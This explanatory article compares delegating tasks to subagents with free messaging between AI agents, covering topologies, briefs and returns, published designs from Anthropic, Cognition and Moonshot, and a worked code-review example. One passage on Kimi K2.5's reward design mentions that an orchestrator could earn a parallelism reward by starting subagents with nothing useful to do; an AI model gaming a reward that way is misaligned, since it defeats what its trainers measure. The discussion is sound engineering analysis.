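# Delegating tasks to subagents compared with free messaging between AI agents

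## Agents, subagents and the two ways of connecting them

Delegating to subagents and free messaging are two ways of connecting AI agents so that several can work on one job. An agent that delegates gives a subagent a bounded task and gets one result back. With free messaging, agents can send each other any message at any time. AI companies now offer both, often in the same product. The choice affects what a group of agents can get done, how mistakes spread, what a run costs, and how much of the work a person can follow or stop.

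### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. On its own, a language model takes in text, produces more text and stops. It reads and writes in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one, and companies usually charge by the token. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program and gives it tools, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then picks another action, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

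*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, formalizes this loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation x_t and has a memory m_t. It selects the relevant context, c_t = φ(x_t, m_t), uses it to reason and plan, takes an action u_t, and gets an output o_t from the tool. It then updates its memory to m_{t+1} = ψ(m_t, h_t), where h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t) records the step. In this model, one agent can affect another only by changing what the other observes or remembers. A scheme for connecting agents therefore consists mostly of rules for whose text reaches whom, and when.

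The practical bottleneck is the context window, the text a model can consider at one time. Its size is limited, and an agent that reads long files and error logs fills it quickly.

An agent can start another agent by calling a tool. In the simplest design that *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) describes, the main agent calls a tool named call_agent with a task, just as it would call a tool to read a file, and the other agent's answer comes back as the tool's result. The agent that splits up the job and combines the results is the parent, or orchestrator. The agent it starts is a subagent, which has its own context window. The parent's task description is the brief, and the result the subagent passes back is the return.

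### Why one agent is often not enough

The most common reason to use a second agent is to save space in the first one's context window. In the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a subagent when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that the main agent won't need again. The subagent reads this material and returns only a summary. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, adds that separate contexts keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with each other. It also lists saving time as a benefit, since ten agents can read one document each instead of a single agent reading all ten in sequence.

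A second agent can also check the first agent's work. An agent that reviews its own work still has the reasoning that led to it in its context. AI Engineer's *Multi-Agent Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes a security-review method by Eugene Yan and Henna Dattani that avoids this. One agent looks for flaws in some code. A second agent then receives the reported flaw and the code in a fresh environment, without the first agent's conversation or working files, and looks for reasons why the report is wrong. The benefit is limited because two agents that run on the same model can share the same blind spots.

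Adding more agents doesn't always help, though. Each one uses its own tokens, and an agent has to divide the job and combine the results, extra work that a single agent avoids (coordination overhead). OpenAI recommends staying with one agent when each step depends directly on the one before, or when several agents would compete to change the same thing. Schmid thinks most tasks that seem to need a multi-agent system work fine with a single well-written call to a subagent.

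### Five properties that separate the schemes

Delegate-and-return and free messaging differ in five ways. In their pure forms they look like this:

| Property | Delegate-and-return | Free messaging |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Who may address whom | Parent to subagent, subagent to parent | Any agent to any other |
| When | Once at the start, once at the end | At any time |
| In what form | A brief goes out, one result comes back | Messages of any content |
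| How long an agent lives | Until it returns its result | Across many tasks and exchanges |
| Who holds the overall goal | The parent | No single agent has to |

Real systems don't line up neatly in either column, because a developer can change each property and leave the others alone.

In the first version of the multi-agent system in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, subagents could only return results to their parent, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*. The second version gave each agent an address and a tool for sending messages to the others. Claude Code can also start a subagent with a list of the other named agents in the session. The subagent can write to any of them, and its result still goes back to the agent that called it.

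A parent can wait for its subagent to finish, or it can keep working and receive the result later as a notification. Neither choice changes which agents may talk to each other. In OpenAI's guide, an agent can also queue a message for another agent that is already running, give it more work after it finishes, or interrupt it without erasing its context. With tools like these, the brief no longer has to contain everything, because the parent can send corrections while the subagent is working.

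The choice between delegation and messaging doesn't fully determine how much context agents share. In Claude Code, a parent agent normally gives a subagent only a written brief, so Anthropic advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions in it. But Claude Code also has forks, which are subagents that start with the parent's entire conversation so far. A fork still works separately and returns a single result. In August, Anthropic (2026) released messaging between separate Claude Code sessions. No parent agent controls these sessions, and either one can write to the other unprompted. But a message contains only text that the sending agent writes, and Anthropic specifies that it never includes the sender's conversation history or files. A message therefore passes on far less context than a fork receives, even though the sessions can contact each other more freely.

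Claude Code's two built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning run once and can't be resumed, but a parent can resume most others later with their full history intact. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes subagents from "teammates" mainly by lifetime. Subagents end after one bounded task, while teammates stay alive across many assignments and become familiar with their part of the work. The teammates in that article can't easily share findings while they work, whereas those in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* message each other directly. Anthropic uses the same word for two designs that differ on the first property in the table, which is a good reason to compare systems by their properties rather than their product names.

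The last property, who holds the overall goal, concerns authority, which AI Engineer treats as separate from communication. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a manager agent can call a specialist as a tool and keep responsibility for the reply, or it can hand the conversation to the specialist, which then answers the user. The two agents are connected either way, but the handoff changes which one is in charge. In a Claude Code team, any teammate can message any other, but one session remains the lead for as long as the team exists, creating the tasks and combining the findings. OpenAI's version is similar, with a root agent that writes the final answer. Both are mixed schemes, with a parent that receives results and agents that can also message each other.

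### The star and the mesh

A topology is the pattern of which agents may communicate with each other. Pure delegation with one parent forms a star, with the parent in the middle connected to each subagent and no connections between subagents. Free messaging forms a mesh, with a connection between every pair of agents.

A star of n agents, counting the parent, has n−1 links, one between the parent and each other agent. In a mesh, every agent has a link to each of the n−1 others. Since each link joins two agents, the total is n(n−1)/2. Ten agents need 9 links in a star and 45 in a mesh. Eighty agents, the size of the largest groups in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), need 79 in a star and 3,160 in a mesh. Adding one more agent to a group of 80 would add one link in a star and 80 in a mesh.

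When subagents can start their own subagents, the star becomes a tree. Claude Code allows this down to three layers by default. The number of links is still n−1 for n agents, because each new agent adds only one link, to its parent.

These counts are of possible channels, not traffic, so a mesh of eighty agents that rarely write to each other could carry fewer messages than a busy star. The drawback of the star's few links is that when one subagent finds something another needs, the parent has to notice that it matters and pass it on. Anthropic calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason and warns that important details often get lost or summarized away after several such handoffs.

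The drawing is a little misleading when agents share state, meaning files, task lists or forums that several agents read and write. Eighty agents that post on one forum form a mesh for most purposes, because each can read what the others post, even though there are only eighty links, one from each agent to the forum.

### Where the two schemes come from

Both schemes are much older than language models. Delegate-and-return resembles a subroutine call, in which a program passes inputs to a smaller routine, waits, and continues once it has the result. Free messaging is like a message-passing program, in which separate processes run at the same time and affect each other by sending messages.

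Researchers in artificial intelligence were already combining the two in 1980, when Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* described a way for computers in a network to distribute work by bidding for it. One of Smith's examples is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. A computer with plenty of processing power but no sensors announces a task to the whole network. The announcement gives the type of task, the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in the right area), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. A computer with three sensors bids by sending its position and a list of the sensors. The first computer, now the "manager", awards it the contract and names the two sensors it should use. The "contractor" does the work and sends back a report. It can also split the task and announce the parts itself, becoming the manager of those parts.

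The contract net is a mixture on the five properties. Every computer can message every other one, and they share no memory, much like a mesh. But each task has one manager, who receives the result and can cancel the contract, and the tasks form a hierarchy. Smith also included a message type for sending each other unrequested partial results. Even so, Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that split into fairly independent subtasks, where the computers have little need to communicate while they work. A follow-up paper, *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981), described the wider field as cooperation among "decentralized and loosely coupled" problem solvers. Smith used "loosely coupled" to mean that they spend most of their time computing rather than communicating.

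### An example: reviewing a login service

Code review is a standard example of multi-agent work. In Anthropic's guide to agent teams, three agents check a change for security, performance and test coverage, and OpenAI's guide has a nearly identical example. The following invented version adds a complication.

A company's login service takes 250 milliseconds to let a user in, mostly because it has to query a central database of accounts. A developer proposes storing the result of each successful login for ten minutes, so that the service can skip the query and let the same user back in within 30 milliseconds. The developer asks an agent to review the change, and this agent becomes the parent of three reviewers it starts, one each for security, speed and tests. The four agents have three links between them if they form a star and six if they form a mesh.

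The speed reviewer measures repeat logins, finds them about eight times faster, and is ready to recommend the change. The security reviewer, however, finds a flaw. If an administrator locks an account because someone has stolen the password, the thief can still log in until the ten minutes are up. The obvious fix is to query the database at every login again, but that loses most of the time saved. The speed reviewer's measurement is correct for the code as written, but its conclusion is wrong for any version the company could safely use. The speed reviewer's task would not reveal this. The security finding has to reach either the speed reviewer or whichever agent writes the final review, and that agent has to recognize how it affects speed.

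In a mesh, the security reviewer could write directly to the speed reviewer, but having a channel doesn't ensure that agents use it well. Anthropic observed in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to deal with each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The two cases differ in lifetime, goals and authority, so the comparison doesn't show which of these causes the trouble.

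## How delegating a task and returning a result works

Delegation works in rounds. The parent splits a job, writes a brief for each part, starts the subagents and reads what they return. It then either combines the results or starts another round. In pseudocode:

```
run(task, context, layers_left):
    if layers_left == 0 or one agent can manage the task:
        return work_alone(task, context)
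    results = []
    repeat:
        parts = split(task, results)
        for each part, in parallel:
            brief  = write_brief(part, select_from(context, results))
            answer = run(brief.task, brief.context, layers_left - 1)
            results.add(check(answer))
    until the results are good enough
    return combine(task, results)
```

A language model makes nearly every decision in this procedure. It splits the job, writes the briefs, and checks and combines the answers, all by reading and writing text. A parent agent may therefore divide the same job differently from one run to the next. The surrounding program mainly starts the subagents, delivers their answers and enforces limits such as the number of subagent layers.

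### One round, step by step

The parent first has to decide whether the job needs subagents at all. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes early versions that started 50 subagents for simple questions. The developers then wrote into the parent's instructions that finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents.

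The parent then writes a brief for each subagent. Anthropic's briefs contain an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. The developers settled on this after trying shorter briefs. When the parent wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025.

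UT Austin's lecture slides, *orchestration patterns*, include a brief with the same four parts for a small bug hunt. The subagent has to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may search two folders but not edit anything, and it should stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. A stopping rule is useful because a subagent can't see the rest of the job, so it has little basis for judging when more searching is a waste.

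The parent also chooses how much of its context to copy to the subagent. A short brief takes few tokens but may leave out something the subagent needs. A fork starts with the parent's whole conversation, which avoids that problem, but every fork has to process all of it. Ten forks of a 100,000-token conversation process a million tokens in total before any of them starts work.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for parent agents, defines a new subagent by its role description r, the model m that runs it, a set of tools τ and a local context c, which holds the brief. Restricting the tools limits a subagent more firmly than any instruction in the brief, because a subagent told not to edit files might still edit one if it has a tool that can.

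While the subagents work, the parent can wait or carry on. Anthropic's 2025 system waited for each whole batch, which kept things simple but meant that one slow search could hold up everything. A parent that carries on can act on early results, but it then has to deal with answers that arrive in any order and may contradict each other. (Some products also let it send messages to a subagent that is still running, which the next section covers.)

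When a subagent returns its result, the parent has to judge work it didn't see. It can ask for evidence that is quick to check, like the file and line in the bug hunt. It can also repeat a test or have another agent check the work. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent goes through the finished report and the documents behind it to find a source for each claim. Checking takes tokens and time, but a parent that skips it is relying on the summary being accurate.

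### Subagents that start subagents

The procedure above is recursive, since `run` calls itself. If every agent starts k subagents and there are d layers below the top, the total is k + k² + … + k^d subagents. With five subagents each and three layers, that is 5 + 25 + 125 = 155, which is why products limit depth.

A tree lets the group read far more material than fits in any one context window. If each of the 125 agents at the bottom reads 100,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token summary, together they read 12.5 million tokens. As long as every layer keeps its summaries that short, no agent above them has to read more than 5,000 tokens of summaries.

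The drawback is the distance between workers. If an agent at the bottom of one main branch finds something that an agent at the bottom of another needs, the finding has to go up to the top and down again, through five other agents. If each of the five has a 90% chance of recognizing that the finding matters and passing it on, it arrives 59% of the time. The 90% is invented, and real agents' mistakes wouldn't be independent, but each layer adds another chance for the finding to be lost.

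### The login review under delegation

The problem occurs even in the login service from the previous section, which needs only one layer of subagents. The parent agent writes separate briefs for three reviewers, who all start at the same time. It asks one how an attacker could exploit the change, another how much time the change saves, and the third which cases the tests miss.

The speed reviewer returns its measurement and recommends the change. The security reviewer reports the flaw with locked accounts and the obvious fix, which is to query the database at every login. The speed reviewer has finished by then, and neither reviewer sees the other's result. Only the parent has both the flaw and the time saved by skipping the query in its context.

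The finding can fail to reach the developer at this step. A careless parent would simply list the returns, saying that the change makes repeat logins about eight times faster and that it has one security flaw with a simple fix. Both statements are correct, but a developer who reads them will expect the fixed version to be fast. It won't be, because the fix brings back the slow query.

Delegation can still handle this case if the parent notices the connection and starts a second round. The parent could send the speed reviewer the security finding and ask for a fix that keeps the saving, such as deleting the stored login whenever an administrator locks the account. It could also run the security review first and include the result in the speed reviewer's brief, but then the two reviews would no longer run in parallel, and the parent would have to guess in advance which findings will matter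 to which reviewer.

Companies that sell such systems haven't fully solved this problem. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a parent agent that manages several other Devins. One of the company's open problems is how a child agent can report a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of an April 2026 post by Cognition.

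### What isolation buys

The best-known reason for keeping subagents apart despite that problem is that each one starts with a clean context. Language models tend to make worse decisions as their context gets longer, which developers call context rot. An agent that has spent hours on some code has a context full of instructions, command output and abandoned ideas. Cognition therefore gives its review agent only the changed lines and lets it reread whatever else it needs from scratch. ZenML reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and that about 58% of those bugs are severe. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, but they are notable because the reviewer is checking Devin's own code.

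The clean context also lets the reviewer question things the coding agent took for granted, including an insecure design that the user asked for. But some of its complaints go against the user's wishes or fall outside the task, so the coding agent, which has the user's instructions, has to decide which ones to act on.

Separate contexts also make agents more independent. An agent that follows a misleading lead early in a search tends to keep building on it, but another agent starting fresh may go a different way. Subagents can also work at the same time. Anthropic had its parent agent start three to five subagents at once, each using at least three tools in parallel, and found that this cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

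The remaining benefit is compression. Anthropic's post describes search as essentially compression, in which subagents read a great deal and pass on the little that matters. Compression makes the tree above possible, but delegation also loses information at this step.

### What the return leaves out

The brief is a subagent's only source of information about what the delegating agent needs. The subagent usually returns its answer without explaining how it reached it.

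Uncertainty is easily lost when a subagent returns only its answer. Suppose a subagent finds a company's revenue in three places, and one figure disagrees with the other two. It may return the majority figure without mentioning the disagreement. A parent that gets ten bare numbers from ten subagents can't tell which one is uncertain.

Returns also leave out failed attempts. "Found nothing" could mean that a subagent searched thoroughly, that it used bad search terms, or that its search tool was broken. When users reported that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the developers couldn't tell why until they started recording full traces. A parent that sees only the returns has the same problem, and it may also send the next subagent to repeat an approach that already failed.

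A fact is most easily lost when only another worker would recognize its importance. In the login review, suppose the speed reviewer notices that a stored login still works after the user changes the password. It leaves this out of its report because the problem has nothing to do with speed, though the security reviewer would have considered it serious. This is worse than the stuck finding about locked accounts, because even the parent never sees the fact and so can't connect it to security.

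A parent can use the brief to ask for some of this, including a level of confidence, a list of what failed, and anything odd outside the task. The bug-hunt brief from UT Austin calls for one cause and one fix, so a subagent that finds a second possible cause has no place to report it. But everything extra in the return uses up the parent's context, and saving that context was much of the reason to delegate.

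Anthropic recommends having subagents save large results in files and return only a reference. It compares passing every result through the parent's conversation to a "game of telephone", because details get lost along the way. Files preserve those details and save the tokens needed to copy them. This only partly solves the problem, because some agent still has to open the right file, which requires some idea of what it might contain.

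### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's research feature is an early and well-documented example of the whole cycle. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents with separate search tasks. Each subagent searches, evaluates what it found, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. The lead agent reads their results and decides whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information, it passes the findings to an agent that adds citations.

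The lead agent does little searching itself. Its instructions, which Willison (2025) reprinted in part, tell it to do any quick initial planning and then leave extensive tool use to the subagents, which typically run three at a time.

In the most quoted result, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and didn't find it. This question is close to ideal for delegation because each company's board can be looked up independently.

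Anthropic reports the gain as a relative increase but doesn't give the two scores it was calculated from. The increase could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

The group also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. In a separate analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and that token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concluded that groups of agents do better mostly because they use more tokens on a problem.

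That explanation makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. The comparison didn't control for token use, so it can't separate the benefit of dividing up the work from the benefit of doing more of it. It didn't control for the models either, since only the group included Sonnet 4. A fairer comparison would be with a single agent that had the same token budget and a way to clear its context when it fills up. A later section covers tests of that kind. The 80% figure doesn't settle the question, because it is a correlation from a different test. It suggests that using more tokens helps, however the agents are arranged.

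In its post, Anthropic advises against the design when all the agents need the same context or when their tasks depend heavily on each other. It says that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. It also warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave.

### Cognition's objection to splitting work

The day before Anthropic's post came out, Cognition published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its two principles, according to *Context Engineering* (2025), are that agents should share full traces, not only individual messages, and that actions carry implicit decisions, which lead to bad results when they conflict.

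*Cognition / Devin* retells Cognition's example of building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A parent agent asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game. The parent then has to combine the two pieces, even though both subagents misunderstood what was needed.

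Giving both subagents the user's original request would help here, but Cognition argues that it isn't enough in practice. By the time a real agent delegates, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user, run tools and made choices that affect what the request means. Even if the parent copies all of this to its subagents, they will still clash when they work in parallel, according to *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), notes on a session with Cognition's Walden Yan. They may write in different styles, call different interfaces or each write the same function.

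This last step is the core of the argument. A parent can copy only the decisions that have already been made when it writes the brief, but a subagent makes many more as it works, such as what to name things, what format to store data in and how to treat an empty input. Cognition advised using one agent that does everything in sequence, so that each action can take account of all the earlier ones. For jobs too long for one context window, it suggested a separate model that compresses the history into the decisions that matter.

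Unstated decisions matter more when the subagents' pieces of work have to fit together. Two subagents that look up the boards of different companies also make such decisions, such as which website to open first, but these rarely conflict. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, made a similar distinction in its reply. Plushcap's summary of that reply, *how and when to build multi agent systems*, says that tasks that mostly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that mostly involve writing. On this view, Anthropic and Cognition were both right, because Anthropic was describing research and Cognition was describing code.

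*The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), a thread on the social network Bluesky, also denies that the two posts conflict. It points out that Cognition's compression model is itself a second agent. That seems fair, and it means Cognition's design can also lose information in a summary. But the compression model doesn't make changes at the same time as another agent, so it avoids the clash that most worried Cognition.

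Cosine, a competitor that sells coding agents, disagreed with Cognition. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* likens dismissing these systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. But programs that run on several cores need careful rules about what may change shared data, which is roughly Cognition's point. According to ZenML's site, Cosine's system of orchestrator and worker models achieved a 31% improvement on a software benchmark. Cosine had also trained those models specially, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

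Cognition has since partly changed its position. In April 2026 it wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". That means several agents may read, review and advise, but only one makes changes. The review agent fits this rule, but it goes against the earlier advice to share full traces, since it works better without the coding agent's history.

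Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that splits a large task among several Devins. They work in parallel, each on its own virtual machine, and each can test its own changes before reporting back. Separate machines keep the agents from overwriting each other's files, but because several agents are writing at once, their unstated decisions can still conflict, and the coordinator has to resolve those conflicts afterwards. According to ZenML, Cognition still dismisses networks of agents that negotiate freely with each other as "mostly a distraction".

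### Models trained to delegate

All of the systems so far depend heavily on prompts that tell a model how to delegate. Cognition found limits to this when it tried delegation in reverse, putting a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, in charge and letting it ask a larger model for help. The small model was poor at knowing when it needed help and what to ask, which Cognition concluded was mainly a matter of training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted more broadly that models trained to work together would replace multi-agent systems built on elaborate prompts.

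The best-documented example is Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a parent agent, or orchestrator, that learns when and how to create its own subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls it the only public industrial case in its collection that discloses training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

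Moonshot trained only the parent. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their answers in training like results from any other tool. It did this because it is hard to tell from the final answer which agents deserve the reward. A group can get the right answer even if one subagent made a mistake, or the wrong answer even if most of them did well. With the subagents fixed, any improvement has to come from better delegation.

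The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the group did the task. With r_perf alone, the parent had too little reason to experiment and could settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. Moonshot added r_parallel to reward starting subagents. But a parent can earn that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Both extra terms could still distort what the parent learns, for instance by encouraging trivial subtasks, so Moonshot shrank their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, leaving only r_perf by the end.

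Moonshot also limited each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes when subagents work side by side. In each stage t, the parent takes some steps of its own and may start a group of subagents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Suppose the parent takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps, though the agents take 53 steps in total. If the parent splits the longest task evenly between two subagents, the critical-step count falls to 16. Adding another subagent that needs 5 steps would not change the count. Splitting work more evenly therefore lowers the count, which measures time rather than money and leaves out extra work that runs alongside the slowest subagent.

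The training tasks included no instruction for the parent to use subagents. Many needed a wide search across independent sources or several separate lines of reasoning, and a single agent would have struggled to finish them within the step limits.

The trained model did better with subagents than alone on all three tests Moonshot used:

| Test | Single agent | With subagents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| BrowseComp (obscure facts on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
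| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gain on Moonshot's own test is the least surprising, because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward splitting. On WideSearch, the group also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with a larger advantage at higher targets. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference value, while the group's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value.

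Moonshot also tested BrowseComp with a single agent that discards its history when its context gets too full. This agent scored 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points, compared with the group's gain of 17.8. The group still scored higher and needed substantially fewer critical steps, but most of its accuracy gain on this test seems to come from keeping the context window from filling up, which doesn't require a second agent.

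The maximum group size has grown since. Kimi put the limit for K2.5 at 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. These are limits on what the products can run, and don't show that most tasks benefit from groups that large.

Moonshot's method also trains only the parent, which can learn to split jobs well, write clearer briefs and make better use of the results. The subagents stay fixed, so they don't learn which doubts to mention or which side discoveries another agent might need. In the login review, this training might produce a parent that is quicker to see what the locked accounts mean for speed, but it wouldn't teach the speed reviewer to mention the password problem.

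## How free messaging between agents works

With free messaging, an agent can share a discovery immediately. In the login review, the speed reviewer could tell the security reviewer about the password problem while both were still working, instead of leaving the problem out of its report. Whether this helps depends on which agent gets the message, when that agent reads it and what it does next. These depend partly on the program that runs the agents and partly on the language models.

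### One message, from sender to effect

An agent needs the recipient's address to send a message. Anthropic explains that in a Claude Code team, the lead gives each teammate a name that serves as its address, and a file lists the members. An agent can't write to the whole team at once, so it has to message each teammate separately.

Addresses can go out of date. According to Anthropic, the list of names that a Claude Code subagent may start with leaves out any agent named later. A new agent can also take over an old agent's name. Claude Code then doesn't deliver a message meant for the old agent, and tells the sender which agent the name now reaches.

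In a mesh, the sender also has to choose the right recipient, because no parent does this for it. It usually has less information than a parent would about what the other agents are doing.

Next, the program puts the message in the recipient's mailbox, which holds messages for the agent to read. In a Claude Code team, each mailbox is a file, and the program reports a message as sent once it has written the message to that file. The sender knows that the message reached the mailbox, but not whether the recipient has read it.

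A language model receives new text only when the program next calls it, so a message can't affect the recipient before its next step. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* specifies that the recipient reads messages between tool calls and that a message never interrupts a running tool. An agent waiting for a 20-minute test to finish may therefore read an urgent message 20 minutes late.

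Some programs can delay a message further, until the end of the recipient's turn. A turn is the series of steps an agent takes between receiving a prompt and stopping. GitHub lets developers who build on its Copilot agent either insert a message into the current turn or queue it until the turn ends. GitHub suggests inserting corrections and queueing extra work. These messages come from an application, but the same choice applies to messages between agents.

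An agent that has finished its turn is idle and won't read anything until the program running it starts a new turn. Claude Code starts one when a message arrives from another session. In OpenAI's Codex, an ordinary message waits in the mailbox, and waking an idle agent requires a different action. In *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a reading of the Codex source code, Shi argues that this separation keeps messages from creating work by accident. An agent doesn't need a new turn to learn that another agent has finished.

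If a message doesn't wake its recipient, it may go unread. *Event-Driven Agent Communication for Codex*, a user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes messages to Codex agents going unacknowledged for hours. The user tried scheduled inbox checks, which detected the messages but didn't get the agents to act on them. This is one person's experience, but it shows that delivering a message doesn't ensure the agent will act on it.

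Once the recipient reads the message, the message is more text in its context. The model may change its plan, reply or carry on as before. Its response can depend on the sender. In Claude Code, a subagent treats messages from the agent that started it as normal instructions, including changes of direction. Claude Code labels messages between agents so that the recipient doesn't mistake them for the user's, and no agent's message can count as the user's permission for an action.

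### The login review with messages

Suppose the parent starts the same three reviewers as before but lets them write to each other. After four minutes, the security reviewer finds the flaw with locked accounts. It tells the speed reviewer and asks how the obvious fix would affect the time saved.

The speed reviewer is running a benchmark, so it reads the message three minutes later. It tests a version that queries the database at every login and finds that most of the saving is gone. It then tries deleting the stored login whenever an administrator locks the account, which keeps repeat logins fast. It sends this result to the security reviewer, and both recommend the new fix to the parent.

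The security reviewer knew about the flaw and could directly message the agent that was already set up to measure a fix. This saved a round of delegation, in which the parent would have had to spot the connection between two separate reports, write another brief and wait for the answer.

Messaging could help even more with the password problem, which the parent never saw under delegation. The speed reviewer can mention it to the security reviewer in one sentence. The speed reviewer still has to realize that the problem matters, but that is easier when it knows another agent is working on security.

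But the message also has drawbacks. The parent asked the speed reviewer to measure the proposed change, but the speed reviewer is now designing a different one, and the security reviewer may be doing the same. If the security reviewer is wrong, for example because another part of the service already deletes stored logins for locked accounts, the mistake wastes two agents' time. The parent may also treat their matching reports as independent confirmation when one agent convinced the other. The delegated version protected against this by keeping the agents' contexts separate.

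Suppose the speed reviewer had instead returned its recommendation after three minutes, before the security reviewer wrote to it. According to Anthropic, an ordinary Claude Code subagent would resume with its history intact, but in an interactive session it would report to the agent that resumed it. The security reviewer would therefore get the new measurement, but the parent would have only the old recommendation unless the security reviewer included the change in its own report.

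Even when every message arrives on time, the parent agent sees little of the discussion. Schmid points out that in this kind of team, the parent learns only what the other agents explicitly report back. It can therefore receive an agreed answer without the doubts raised along the way.

### Forums, buses, task lists and debates

With direct messages, the sender chooses who reads what. Other ways of connecting agents move that choice elsewhere:

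| Arrangement | Who or what decides what an agent reads | Common problem |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Direct messages | The sender | The sender picks the wrong agent, or writes to nobody |
| Shared forum | The reader | Agents miss posts or keep reacting to each other |
| Message bus | A router and the agents' subscriptions | The router drops or misdirects a message |
| Shared task list | The agent that claims a task, or a lead that assigns it | The list falls behind the actual work |
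| Debate in rounds | A schedule or a moderator | The agents agree on a wrong answer |

A forum is one form of shared state. Any agent can post to it, and the others read it when they choose. Anthropic gives the example of four agents researching one question through academic papers, industry reports, patents and news. If the agent reading papers finds an important researcher, it records the name in the shared store, and the industry agent can look up the researcher's company. The main advantage over a direct message is that the first agent doesn't have to know who will need the information. An agent that joins later can also read the earlier findings. But every agent has to use tokens to search the store, and an agent that doesn't search it misses what the others found.

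On a message bus, agents publish messages by topic, and a router delivers each message to every agent subscribed to that topic. In Anthropic's example, a company uses agents to handle security alerts. One agent sorts the alerts, sending network problems to one investigator agent and stolen passwords to another. The investigators can publish requests for background information, which another agent answers. The company can add an agent for a new type of threat without changing the existing ones. The weakness is that the router can misclassify an alert. The right investigator then never sees it, and because nothing crashes, the mistake can go unnoticed.

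A task list mostly shows who is doing what. This is enough to keep two agents from doing the same job, as long as they can't both claim it. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes a very simple version by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. There was no parent agent. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, where the others could see it.

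In a debate, agents propose answers and criticize one another's proposals. Anthropic suggests using a debate to find out why an app unexpectedly closes after one message. Five agents each investigate a different cause and try to disprove the others' theories. This is meant to counter anchoring, an agent's tendency to keep building on the first explanation it explores. Anthropic expects the theory that survives to be much more likely to be right, but it gives no measurements, and five agents running on the same model could all miss the same flaw.

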